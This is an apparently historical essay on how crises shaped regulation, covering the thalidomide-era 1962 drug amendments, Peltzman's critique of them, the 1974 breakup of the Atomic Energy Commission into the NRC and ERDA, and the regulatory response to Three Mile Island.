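Kefauver lost nearly everything that dealt directly with prices. Congress dropped the compulsory licences and the 8 per cent fee, and companies could still patent a variant that was no better than the original. The only surviving clause on patents directed the Secretary to answer technical questions from the Commissioner of Patents. Congress widened the FDA's power to inspect drug factories but barred inspectors from examining a company's financial and pricing data. The generic names and advertising rules could make prices easier to compare, but they did not force anyone to cut them. Wilkening adds that in 1984, after the new requirements had lengthened drug development, Congress extended patent protection to make up for time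 lost in the approval process, nearly the opposite of what Kefauver had wanted.

### Which clauses thalidomide explains

The best-known clause of the amendments, which required proof that a drug was effective, is a poor match for the disaster. Thalidomide was unsafe but effective. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a scientific review, describes it as a very effective sedative that also relieved morning sickness. Merrell could probably have met the requirement by showing in a controlled trial that its pill put people to sleep. The clause came from Kefauver's argument about overpriced drugs and was in his bill before anyone suspected thalidomide of causing birth defects. Higby describes the clause as part of the 1961 bill but later writes, in the same article, that Congress added it after thalidomide. The first statement is correct, since the medical association was attacking the clause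 in 1961.

An effectiveness rule may help with safety. Kelsey first objected that Merrell's claims went beyond its clinical evidence, and better studies can uncover harm as well as uselessness. Proof of benefit also helps a reviewer decide how much risk to accept. Merrell's main argument for thalidomide was that people could not kill themselves with it, as they could with barbiturates, and Kelsey did not think that outweighed what was still unknown. This link to safety does not show that thalidomide produced the rule, and Kennedy's phrase "harmful or worthless" joined two complaints that had arisen separately.

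The rules on advertising and generic names also came from the hearings. Kennedy had asked for the factory standards in March 1962. They had no bearing on thalidomide, because a perfectly made tablet would have caused the same injuries.

The trial provisions are a much better match. Merrell had run its trial as a sales campaign, and the FDA did not know who had the drug. The new law let the agency require companies to justify a trial before it began and to keep track of its results. Of all the clauses, the consent rule best supports the strong version of the claim, because its origin is even clearer. The FDA's survey of Merrell's doctors found that many patients had never learned that the drug was experimental, and Senator Jacob Javits of New York added the requirement at the last minute.

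It is harder to say how much the approval rule owed to thalidomide. Kelsey's refusal had succeeded under the 60-day rule, but her experience also showed how much that rule relied on reviewers answering every submission in time. The idea of requiring positive approval dated back to at least 1937, when Copeland proposed it, and thalidomide gave Congress a good reason to adopt it.

The trial provisions moved the start of official review back from the sales application to the first human test. Approval in Carpenter's sense depends on that earlier stage as much as on the standard of evidence. In the American system, the standard of evidence came mainly from the price inquiry and the control of trials mainly from thalidomide.

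Two later accounts give thalidomide too much credit or blame for the 1962 amendments. Clarke, in *50 Years Ago*, an article for the FDA's anniversary, suggests that the legislation might never have been proposed without Kelsey and two members of Congress. But Kefauver had introduced his bill while her dispute with Merrell was still routine paperwork. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a critique of animal testing, calls the law "knee-jerk legislation". That description roughly fits the consent clause but not the effectiveness clause, which followed more than two years of hearings and debate. The critique also treats effectiveness as something that must be proven before human trials, partly in animals. The statute required that proof to come from clinical trials, and animal results only had to justify starting them. The critique's stronger point is that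 routine tests on pregnant rats and mice might have missed the danger, because thalidomide does not cause birth defects in those animals.

### What the FDA settled later

Kelsey thought the greatest change was the rule that a company had to send the FDA its evidence before testing a drug on people. Regulations that took effect on 7 February 1963 set out the details. A company had to describe the drug's chemistry, the animal studies, the planned trials and the doctors who would run them. It also had to report at least once a year, and immediately if alarming side effects appeared. The division of trials into Phases I, II and III comes from these regulations, not the Act.

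The FDA proposed its new rules for drug trials in August 1962, two months before the law passed. The 1938 Act already let the agency set, by regulation, the conditions for exempting experimental drugs, and the trial section of the new law did not take effect until May 1963. So the agency could have tightened its control of trials without a new statute. Before thalidomide, it had lacked the will to use that power, and perhaps the staff.

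Reviewing drugs already on the market was a bigger job. According to FDA histories, Congress ordered the agency to review the effectiveness of every drug it had cleared since 1938. The text of the Act is less direct. It gave those drugs a two-year grace period, after which the Secretary had to withdraw approval if new information showed a lack of substantial evidence of effectiveness. Making those findings required assessing thousands of products, and Congress had not funded the work. Distillations, a history-of-science magazine, argues that Congress has underfunded the FDA every time it has passed a major drug reform, and that the agency has coped by involving drug companies in regulation.

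In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess whether drugs were effective, and the Academy's expert panels judged more than 3,000 products and some 16,000 claims. By 1984 the FDA had found about a thousand of the products ineffective. According to Wilkening, the review removed from the market most fixed-dose combination antibiotics, the kind of product Kefauver's patent clause was meant to discourage.

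Companies fought these decisions in court, mainly over what the Act meant by "adequate and well-controlled". The FDA published a definition in 1969, but a federal court set it aside because the agency had not invited comment, and the agency reissued it in May 1970. A study now needed a clear objective, a sound method of choosing patients and assigning them to groups, and a comparison with, for example, a placebo, another drug or no treatment. Isolated case reports and doctors' general impressions no longer counted. The 1970 definition also ruled out the medical association's 1961 position that widespread use by practising doctors was the only real test of a drug.

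The disputed products included Lutrexin, which the FDA had cleared in 1952. In *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), a federal appeals court overturned the agency's refusal to give the maker a hearing on its evidence. The Supreme Court agreed the next year that the company had earned one, but it upheld the definition and let the FDA deny hearings to companies whose studies plainly fell short of it. Greene and Podolsky (2012), in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals*, call the FDA of 1962 "threadbare". Much of the agency's later authority came from the rules, reviews and lawsuits of the following decade.

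### Peltzman's critique and the replies

In 1973 Peltzman published the best-known case against the law. He found that an average of 41.5 new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single active compound that nobody had sold before, appeared each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 from 1963 to 1970. Other writers who chose different years found similar declines.

To estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the law, Peltzman assumed that companies want a certain stock of drugs on the market and each year close part of the gap between that stock and the existing one. His equation was

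*n* = *a* + *bX* + *cP* − *kN*

Here *n* is the number of new entities in a year, *N* is the number introduced up to the year before, *X* measures prescriptions sold and *P* measures spending on doctors, both about two years earlier. He fitted the equation to the years 1948 to 1962. It explained about 80 per cent of the variation, and the estimate of *k* was 0.67, so companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. With figures for later years, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than actually appeared. He attributed the whole difference to the law.

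He also compared America with Britain. American companies introduced 1.13 new drugs for every one in Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 from 1966 to 1971. Peltzman estimated that patients had lost much more by missing out on useful drugs than they had saved by not buying useless ones, with a net effect like that of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, reports that he found no fall in the proportion of ineffective drugs and put the cost of avoidable sickness and death at $300–400 million a year.

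One weakness of the article is that its equation estimates four coefficients from only 15 years of data. New introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model attributes that drop to the companies' earlier burst of new products, but the conclusion then depends on a predicted recovery that nobody observed. Another explanation is that the easy discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s were running out, although this does not explain why America fell so far behind Britain. Thalidomide also gave companies good reason to test more carefully after 1962 whatever the law required, and a comparison of the years before and after cannot separate this effect from the law's. Peltzman left drug safety to a longer study, so the 5 to 10 per cent figure does not count any injuries that the new trial rules prevented.

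Economists took the argument further than officials did. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the article in the same journal. Milton Friedman publicised the findings in *Newsweek*, and a 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policymakers gave attempts to weigh the law's costs and benefits. By then critics called the problem the "drug lag". According to an article from the Cato Institute, which is hostile to the FDA, developing a drug cost about $24 million in 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Regulation did not cause all of the rise, but the large gap with Britain suggests that it caused a good part. The basic finding, that the law substantially reduced the number of new drugs, has held up better than Peltzman's estimate of its net cost.

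*Peltzman Revisited*, a later working paper, applies his approach to recent rule changes. It estimates that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits, which is some evidence that ordinary delays can do great harm. The pandemic made the gain unusually large, so it is weak evidence about a typical drug.

Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that regulation had also been a major factor in making drug research more expensive and riskier, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. Kefauver had complained in 1961 that 22 companies dominated an industry of about 1,300, and that smaller firms could not afford to compete with them.

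## The breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission, 1971 to 1975

The Energy Reorganization Act, which President Gerald Ford signed on 11 October 1974, abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and divided its work between two new agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor licensing, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over nearly everything else. No reactor accident forced the change. The best-known American reactor accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, happened in 1979, four years after the NRC began work.

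The usual account attributes the breakup to controversy. According to the NRC's *Our History*, attacks on the AEC's regulatory work had become so strong by 1974 that Congress decided to abolish the agency, and supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different bodies should promote and regulate it. That dispute ran for years, so it does not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, which must be sudden. The one sudden shock in this history was the oil embargo of October 1973, which was unrelated to reactor safety.

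### A promoter that also issued licences

Congress created the AEC in 1946 as a five-member civilian commission with a near-monopoly on atomic technology, and its main work was making weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies into the field. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, trace this change mostly to the Cold War. The country had no urgent need for new electricity, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build civilian reactors first and win the prestige. Under the 1954 Act, the AEC had to encourage a commercial industry, protect the public from its hazards, and keep making weapons. Critics later objected to the agency's dual mandate to both promote and regulate the same industry.

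The facts Walker and Wellock report about the 1950s support the AEC's critics, though they wrote their history for the NRC, which had reason to look good beside its predecessor. Utilities were wary of the cost and the risk, so the AEC offered them free research in its laboratories and waived its fuel charges for seven years. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency for Congress, wanted faster progress. In 1956 two of its members, Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore, proposed that the AEC build six plants itself, and the bill narrowly failed. Under this pressure, AEC officials worried more about regulating too much than too little. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

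The two-step licence described earlier dates from this period. Nobody could write general standards for designs that had not been built, so the staff judged each application separately. To start building, a utility only had to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at the proposed site without undue risk. It could settle the remaining safety questions during construction. AEC officials knew this approach was open to dispute but saw no other way to develop the industry quickly.

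In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more plutonium than it consumes, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, told the AEC that the panel lacked enough information to be sure the reactor could operate there safely. While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. Commissioner Thomas Murray revealed the panel's doubts the next day. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the panel's report, and in August the commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. Commissioner Harold Vance said the commissioners would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but that waiting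 might delay a very important programme.

The Joint Committee was furious, and Holifield accused Strauss of acting in a "reckless and arrogant manner". The chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, ordered a staff study of the AEC's licensing, including whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. The staff advised against a split for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would have trouble recruiting qualified people. In 1957 Congress made smaller reforms, which gave the expert panel a basis in law, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every application.

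The AEC opposed all three reforms but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted. That bill, the Price-Anderson Act, added $500 million of government insurance to the $60 million that private insurers would offer for each reactor. General Electric had said it would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the bill passed.

By 1957 reactor licensing included a staff review, outside experts, a hearing and two permits, and Congress had considered and rejected a separate regulator. In 1961 the AEC, on its own, separated licensing from reactor development at the staff level. It moved the regulatory staff from the general manager, who ran the weapons and reactor programmes, to a Director of Regulation who reported directly to the commissioners. But the same five commissioners still oversaw both functions and decided how much of the budget went to safety research.

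Two accidents in the 1960s also had little effect on the agency's structure. In January 1961 an explosion in an Army test reactor in Idaho killed its three operators. The AEC separated its regulatory staff that year, but the change concerned the licensing of private plants, and a military reactor needed no licence. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant in the Detroit breeder reactor, and some of its fuel melted. Little radiation escaped. The accident could have been a natural trigger for reform, because the plant's permit had caused the argument over promotion and safety, but Congress left the AEC intact.

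### Radiation and Calvert Cliffs

In the mid-1960s utilities suddenly began buying nuclear plants in large numbers. They ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, most of them far larger than any then running. Between 1965 and 1970 the licensing and inspection caseload rose by about 600 per cent, while the regulatory staff grew by about half. The average time to process a construction permit rose from a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. The new plants also gave many more communities a reason to care about reactor safety, and some companies wanted to build close to cities.

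Fallout from weapons tests had already made the public afraid of radiation in the 1950s. Under limits in force since 1961, a plant could expose any one neighbour to 0.5 rem a year (the rem measures radiation's biological effect) and large populations to an average of 0.17 rem. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, calculated that exposing everyone in the country to 0.17 rem a year would cause 17,000 extra cases of cancer annually. They later raised the figure to 32,000. The AEC replied that plants released only a small fraction of what the rules allowed. That was a fair answer about the actual danger, but it left people wondering why the limit had to be so high. In 1971, while still defending its limits, the AEC proposed design targets that would keep a neighbour's exposure to about one per cent of the individual limit. It could tighten its own rules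 under pressure, but in doing so it seemed to admit that the critics had been right.

The legal dispute over the National Environmental Policy Act was more damaging. The act, which took effect on 1 January 1970, required every federal agency to prepare a detailed statement of environmental effects before any major action. The AEC therefore had to consider effects such as the hot water that plants discharged into rivers and bays, over which it had said it had no authority. Its December 1970 rules required licensing boards to ignore environmental effects other than radiation unless somebody raised them, and in older cases nobody could raise them at all. The boards also had to accept other agencies' certificates, for example on water quality, without weighing the harm themselves.

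Local groups challenged these rules over a plant that the Baltimore Gas and Electric Company was building at Calvert Cliffs on Chesapeake Bay. On 23 July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the AEC. Judge J. Skelly Wright held that the agency had to weigh environmental costs and benefits for itself at every important stage, even if nobody objected. He wrote that the AEC's narrow reading of the law made a mockery of it.

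James Schlesinger, an economist who became the AEC's chairman a few weeks later, decided not to appeal. That autumn he told the industry that the commission should act as a referee and that companies would have to defend their own interests. He added licensing staff, and in 1972 the agency replaced its seven regulatory divisions with three directorates. Even so, licensing nearly stopped while the staff prepared the environmental reviews.

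Calvert Cliffs therefore changed what officials reviewed, one of the four features of an oversight regime. The change came from a court applying a law that covered the whole federal government, three years before Congress abolished the AEC.

### The core cooling hearings

The third dispute concerned the worst accident that engineers considered plausible, in which a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. The radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so an emergency core cooling system has to flood the core quickly or the fuel may melt. The AEC had long relied on the containment building to hold in whatever escaped. In 1967 a task force set up by the AEC at the urging of the advisory panel concluded that, in the new large reactors, a molten core could break through the containment if emergency cooling failed. From then on, protecting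 the public depended heavily on a cooling system that nobody had tested at anything near full size.

Since the early 1960s the AEC had planned to build a reactor in Idaho for such tests. Walker and Wellock blame its delays on weak management, a design change and a shortage of money. They also report that the AEC moved funds from this and other safety work to the fast breeder, which both the agency and the Joint Committee considered urgent. The advisory panel and the AEC's own regulators complained, without effect. This is the best evidence in the record that the dual mandate did practical harm.

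In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary experiments on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. When they let the water escape and injected emergency coolant, steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 per cent of the new water ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model was too unlike a real reactor for the results to prove much about one, but they were unexpected and cast doubt on the calculations the AEC used to license plants. The agency tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the Joint Committee, while a task force looked for a quick way to settle the issue.

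In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria for emergency cooling. Opponents attacked them in one licensing case after another, so the agency held a single national hearing from 27 January 1972 to 25 July 1973 to settle the matter. The sessions took about six months of that time and produced more than 20,000 pages of transcript. Participants included the four reactor manufacturers, utilities, the AEC's regulatory staff and a coalition of about 60 citizens' groups. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led the coalition's technical case, mainly through Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, and Daniel Ford, an economist.

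Both sides accepted that no one had tested an emergency cooling system on a full-sized reactor, but they disagreed about whether computer models could replace such a test. The manufacturers said that the calculations already assumed the worst at each step, so the real margin of safety was wide. The Union of Concerned Scientists replied that the models left out or simplified important effects, such as the chance that hot fuel rods would swell and block the channels between them. The group wanted the AEC to stop licensing plants until someone had shown that the systems worked.

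Engineers from the AEC's own laboratories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and in Idaho testified that they did not share the agency's confidence. The hearing also revealed memos in which two members of the AEC's regulatory staff had objected to the interim criteria. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, wrote to Schlesinger that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked against full-scale experiments.

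The AEC issued the final rule on 28 December 1973. A utility now had to show by calculation that, in the worst break it could postulate, the metal tubes around the fuel would stay at or below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, 100 degrees less than the interim limit. Above roughly that temperature the metal reacts quickly with steam, which produces more heat and hydrogen and makes the tubes brittle. The rule also limited oxidation to 17 per cent of a tube's thickness, and hydrogen to one per cent of the amount that would form if all the tubing around the fuel reacted. The core had to keep a shape that water could cool, and the utility had to be able to cool it for as long as necessary.

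An appendix listed the assumptions that utilities had to use in their calculations. For example, they had to assume that heat from the fuel was 20 per cent above the standard estimate. For a break in a pipe carrying water to the reactor, they had to assume that the water injected early on was lost, much as it had been in the Idaho experiments.

The hearing forced the AEC to specify precisely, in writing, what a safe cooling system had to achieve, but it brought neither the licensing halt the critics wanted nor looser limits for the manufacturers. Like the environmental reviews, the written requirements were a lasting change in how officials reviewed reactors that the AEC made before the breakup.

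### How an energy plan acquired a regulator

The 1974 Act began as a plan to reorganise the federal government. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on its version of the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), traces the plan to an advisory council led by Roy Ash, a businessman. On the council's advice, President Nixon asked Congress in March 1971 to merge seven departments into four. One of the four, a Department of Natural Resources, would have set policy and funding for the AEC's energy research. The AEC would otherwise have carried on as before, still regulating reactors. The Senate committee held hearings on the 1971 bill but never reported it to the full Senate.

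Nixon tried again on 29 June 1973, when the country was worried about energy, and this time he proposed abolishing the AEC. Its laboratories and staff would form the core of a new research agency, ERDA, which would also take over most federal research on coal and other fuels and help carry out a five-year programme costing $10 billion. A five-member Nuclear Energy Commission would take over licensing. The same bill would have created a Department of Energy and Natural Resources, which was mostly a revival of the department he had proposed in 1971 and was much more controversial than the rest of the bill.

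In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut off shipments to the United States. In a televised address on 7 November, Nixon asked Congress to consider the research agency, ERDA, separately from the rest of the reorganisation and to approve it in the current session. New bills covering both ERDA and the nuclear regulator followed at once. The House passed its bill, H.R. 11510, on 19 December. Its main sponsor was Holifield, who had accused Strauss of recklessness in 1956 and had always wanted faster nuclear development.

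The Senate took longer, and its committee heard from several of the AEC's opponents. Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists testified in December 1973, followed in March by Anthony Roisman, a lawyer for the groups that had won the Calvert Cliffs case. Environmental groups worried that ERDA would favour nuclear power and that the new commission would be too weak. The committee accepted much of their argument, because the administration's bill would have done little more than rename the AEC and keep its regulatory division unchanged. The AEC's sitting commissioners would have moved to the new commission without a new Senate vote. The committee approved a much stronger bill on 29 May 1974 by ten votes to none.

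| Proposal | The AEC's research | Reactor regulation |
|---|---|---|
| March 1971 | The AEC keeps running it, but a new department sets policy and funding | Stays in the AEC |
| June 1973 | Moves to ERDA | Moves to a five-member Nuclear Energy Commission |
| November 1973 | The same, in a bill separate from the new department | The same, with the AEC's commissioners moving over automatically |
| Senate committee, June 1974 | Moves to ERDA, with safeguards for other kinds of energy | Moves to a bipartisan commission with its own research office and new confirmation votes |
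| Act of October 1974 | Moves to ERDA | Moves to the NRC, with five members and offices for reactors, materials and research |

Nixon had resigned by the time the two chambers settled their differences. A memorandum in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), the file on which Ford based his decision, shows that none of the agencies consulted objected, and the AEC recommended approval even though the bill abolished it.

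### Energy research and the case for separation

Officials gave both reasons for the Act at the time, but they put energy research first. The Senate committee began with the need to consolidate scattered research programmes and make the country self-sufficient in energy. It called the separation of regulation from promotion an "additional purpose", which responded to growing criticism of the conflict between the two. The White House memorandum also listed consolidation first, followed by separation, "a reform long sought by many groups". But the committee spent about seven pages justifying the regulator, compared with about nine for ERDA, which suggests that it did not treat separation as an afterthought.

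The Senate Committee on Government Operations attributed the change between the 1971 and 1973 plans to the growing importance of energy research and a wish to make the best use of the AEC's laboratories. In the same period, the AEC lost the Calvert Cliffs case and went through most of the cooling hearings, and these defeats may have turned the administration against the agency. The committee did not mention them, but that is only weak evidence that they did not matter, because an official history was unlikely to dwell on the agency's embarrassments. Still, the committee's explanation makes sense, because once the administration decided to build ERDA out of the AEC, someone had to decide where to put the regulators.

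The AEC's licensing staff could have gone to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) with everyone else. That would have left reactor licensing inside an even larger body whose purpose was to develop new energy technology. It would have been very hard to defend after a hearing in which the AEC's own engineers had questioned its judgement on safety. The plan to create ERDA probably raised the question of who should regulate reactors, and the safety controversy probably made a separate commission the only acceptable answer.

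The oil embargo explains the timing better than the safety controversy does. In June 1973, a single bill covered the new department, the research agency and the nuclear regulator. After the embargo, Nixon separated the two agencies from the department so that Congress could approve them quickly, and the legislation creating them became law within a year. Congress never passed the department in the form he had proposed. The safety dispute was no more urgent in November 1973 than it had been in June, and the administration's witnesses argued that the energy emergency required speed. Without the embargo, Congress might have created a separate regulator a few years later as part of a larger energy bill, or settled for another internal reform, as it had in 1957. The record does not show which was more likely.

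Much the same thing had happened in 1962, when public alarm over thalidomide led Congress to require proof that drugs were effective, a proposal that had come out of an inquiry into drug prices. In both cases, urgency over a different problem led Congress to enact an idea that advocates had held for years.

*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the first detailed account of the Act's passage, appeared half a century later. It covers the NRC and ERDA together and continues into the early 1980s, when the NRC and the Department of Energy, which had absorbed ERDA in 1977, survived efforts to dismantle them. Wellock is the NRC's historian and Boyle is the department's. In a Department of Energy (2025) news item, Boyle says the book highlights "various factors" behind the abolition of the AEC and shows how the agencies coped with "a series of related crises". This account fits the Senate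 report better than the NRC's shorter histories do. The NRC's anniversary summary, for instance, mentions criticism of the dual mandate but omits energy policy.

The two motives also united people who disagreed about nearly everything else. The groups that ERDA had to satisfy included enthusiasts for nuclear power, people who wanted one body to plan all energy research, and opponents who wanted a separate safety agency, according to a study quoted on Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog. The NRC (2014) writes that the industry and antinuclear activists both welcomed the new commission, for different reasons. Utilities could hope that a more credible regulator would issue licences with less trouble, while activists could hope that it would refuse more of them. Both groups could support the Act because it specified very little about how strict the regulator should be.

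### What the NRC inherited

The NRC opened on 19 January 1975 with about 1,900 employees and $140 million for the fiscal year. ERDA had 7,124 employees and $4,193 million, about thirty times the NRC's budget. ERDA's budget and workforce suggest that it was largely the AEC without its regulators. About nine-tenths of its money came from the AEC's old programmes, including $1,542 million for weapons, the largest single item. Some 85,000 contractors' employees in the AEC's laboratories and factories also went to ERDA.

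Nearly all the NRC's staff came from the AEC's regulatory division, which the Senate committee had called "weak and undernourished". In 1969 the division received $9 million, under 4 per cent of the AEC's combined spending on developing and regulating civilian reactors. By 1974 its share was 14 per cent, so the neglect had eased before the breakup. The NRC's first budget was about double what the division had spent the year before, but this overstates the change because the new total included $53 million for safety research, most of which the AEC had previously paid for from its development budget.

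Congress also kept the AEC's arrangement of a chairman and four other commissioners. The first chairman, William Anders, a former astronaut, had been one of the AEC's last commissioners, and another of the first five had been its general counsel. The Act left the 1954 licensing provisions in force, so the NRC still licensed each plant separately, in two steps. The NRC also took over the AEC's regulations, including the new cooling criteria and the environmental reviews. Of the four features of an oversight regime, the Act changed who decided. It left almost unchanged what officials reviewed, when they reviewed it, and their power to refuse a licence or shut a plant. The change in who decided was partial, because most of the same engineers reviewed the applications, though they now worked for commissioners with no duty to promote reactors.

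The research office is the part of the law that most clearly matches the controversy. The Senate Committee on Government Operations wanted the regulators to have, for the first time, their own research staff, independent of the people developing the technology. The administration's bill would have left them dependent on ERDA's staff and outside contractors. An independent staff was a direct remedy for the way the AEC had treated the Idaho test reactor. No earlier version of the plan included the office, so it is the best evidence in this case for the strong version of the claim, though it is a fairly small part of the regime.

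The committee also wanted a separate office for the security of nuclear materials, because an internal AEC study had found the protection of privately held plutonium and enriched uranium "entirely inadequate" against theft by terrorists. It was planning for an industry that the AEC expected to grow from 43 reactors to 1,000 by the end of the century. The AEC forecast that reactors in the United States alone would then be producing 600,000 pounds of plutonium a year, though the country had about a hundred reactors in 2000.

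The Act also required companies to report dangerous defects and the NRC to tell Congress about abnormal events at plants. But it left out a committee proposal to make the NRC supply technical studies to citizens' groups opposing a licence. That proposal would have changed how reviews worked more than any other, and its omission suggests that Congress was more willing to give licensing decisions to a new body than to change how those decisions were made.

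After the split, ERDA continued the government's promotion of nuclear power with far more money. Congress did not treat the dual mandate as a fault to remove everywhere, since the federal regulator of savings and loan associations kept a similar one until 1989. The NRC's independence and its licensing method have different origins, and anyone who proposes an NRC for AI can consider copying each separately.

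The NRC's independence is also less secure than its five-member structure suggests. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*, President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations in May 2025, and in June he dismissed Commissioner Chris Hanson, the first time a president had removed a sitting member. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank, described the revision's aim as faster, more efficient and more consistent licensing. Utilities had complained to the AEC about much the same licensing problems in the 1960s.

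## Three Mile Island: an accident after the regulator was built

The NRC came out of a controversy and an energy plan, and it had been open for four years when Three Mile Island had the kind of reactor accident its critics had warned about. The accident is a useful test of whether disasters determine the form of oversight. If they do, the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power should have changed the form of reactor licensing, even with a regulator already in place.

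At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a minor fault at the plant's second reactor, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, made the pressure rise. A relief valve opened as it should, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it, so the operators thought it was shut while cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators worried that the system was filling up with water and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. About half the core melted. The building held in most of the radiation. One estimate of the extra cancer deaths among the two million people within 50 miles was 0.7, compared with some 325,000 who would die of cancer anyway.

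For several days nobody in charge knew how bad the damage was. The governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and over the weekend some NRC officials wrongly believed a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. The accident fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event far better than the long dispute before the 1974 Act, because it was sudden and frightening, it happened in one place, and everybody learned of it at about the same time.

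### What the Kemeny commission found

President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the accident. The Kemeny commission reported on 30 October (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979). Other inquiries had blamed the operators. The commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if they had left the emergency cooling on, but it thought that poor training, confusing instructions and a badly designed control room had led to their mistake. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The training met the NRC's standard, and the plant's candidates scored above the national average on the NRC's examinations, so the standard itself was too low.

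Part of the problem was what the NRC chose to review. Applicants had to analyse accidents in which one thing failed, but several things failed at Three Mile Island. The NRC strictly reviewed only equipment labelled "safety-related". The relief valve did not have that label because a second valve behind it could block a leak, and the second valve did not have it because the relief valve was in front.

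The regulators had also concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe, the subject of the emergency cooling hearings of 1972 and 1973. Such a break happens so fast that the equipment has to handle it without help from the operators. A small leak develops slowly, and the outcome can depend on the operators, whom the NRC had treated as an extra margin of safety. The Kemeny commission called the preoccupation with large breaks a major flaw. The fight over emergency cooling probably strengthened that preoccupation but did not create it, because the AEC and its advisers had settled on the large break as the worst case before the hearings began.

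The accident followed a clear warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators there also interrupted the emergency cooling. One of the manufacturer's senior engineers asked for new instructions to operators 13 months before Three Mile Island, but none went out. The NRC classified the incident as a "valve malfunction" in its published account and left out what the operators had done. An NRC inspector spent about five months trying to interest his superiors in the problem, then went directly to two of the commissioners, meeting them a week before the accident.

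The Kemeny commission also doubted that the 1974 split had worked. It found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" survived among senior staff, and one sitting commissioner testified that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The NRC was slow to apply new standards to old plants and made little use of fines. If a problem affected many plants, the staff could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an outside panel that advised the NRC, asked for further accident analysis before the second reactor at Three Mile Island began commercial operation. The staff classed the request as generic, and the reactor got its licence in 1978.

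These findings come from testimony and individual cases, and nobody can compare them with what an undivided AEC would have done. But the NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, and their habits probably didn't change when they moved to the new agency. The two-step licence also made change harder, because the full safety review came only near the end of construction, when the owner had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars and officials were reluctant to order major alterations.

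The Kemeny commission proposed replacing the agency's five-member commission with a single administrator from outside the agency, whom the president would appoint with the Senate's consent and could dismiss at any time. During the accident, the commissioners had taken over advising the governor without any procedure for deciding what to advise, and they had spent time on the details of a press release. The Kemeny commission was willing to give up some of the regulator's independence from the White House to make it more independent of industry.

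### A stronger chairman instead

Carter (1979), in *Remarks Announcing Actions in Response to the Commission's Report*, said he agreed fully with the recommendations but declined the most important one. He kept the five commissioners and promised to give their chairman the powers of a chief executive. He also put the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge of emergencies outside the plant and asked the government to carry out almost all the rest of the report's 44 recommendations.

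The NRC had already stopped issuing licences while it tightened its rules. Carter endorsed the pause but wanted it over within six months, because the revolution in Iran had just shown the danger of relying on imported oil. An earlier oil crisis had sped up the NRC's creation in 1974, and this one limited how long it could stop licensing after an accident.

The new arrangement became law in 1980 because Congress did not disapprove it. Carter's *Message to the Congress Transmitting Amendments to Reorganization Plan No. 1* (1980) described the aim as better management "while preserving the advantages of the Commission form". The five commissioners kept policy, rules and formal decisions on licences. Nearly everything else went to the chairman, who ran the staff through an executive director and proposed candidates for the senior posts, subject to the other commissioners' approval. The chairman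 also took sole charge of any emergency at a particular plant, a direct response to the accident, which five commissioners had tried to manage together and had handled badly.

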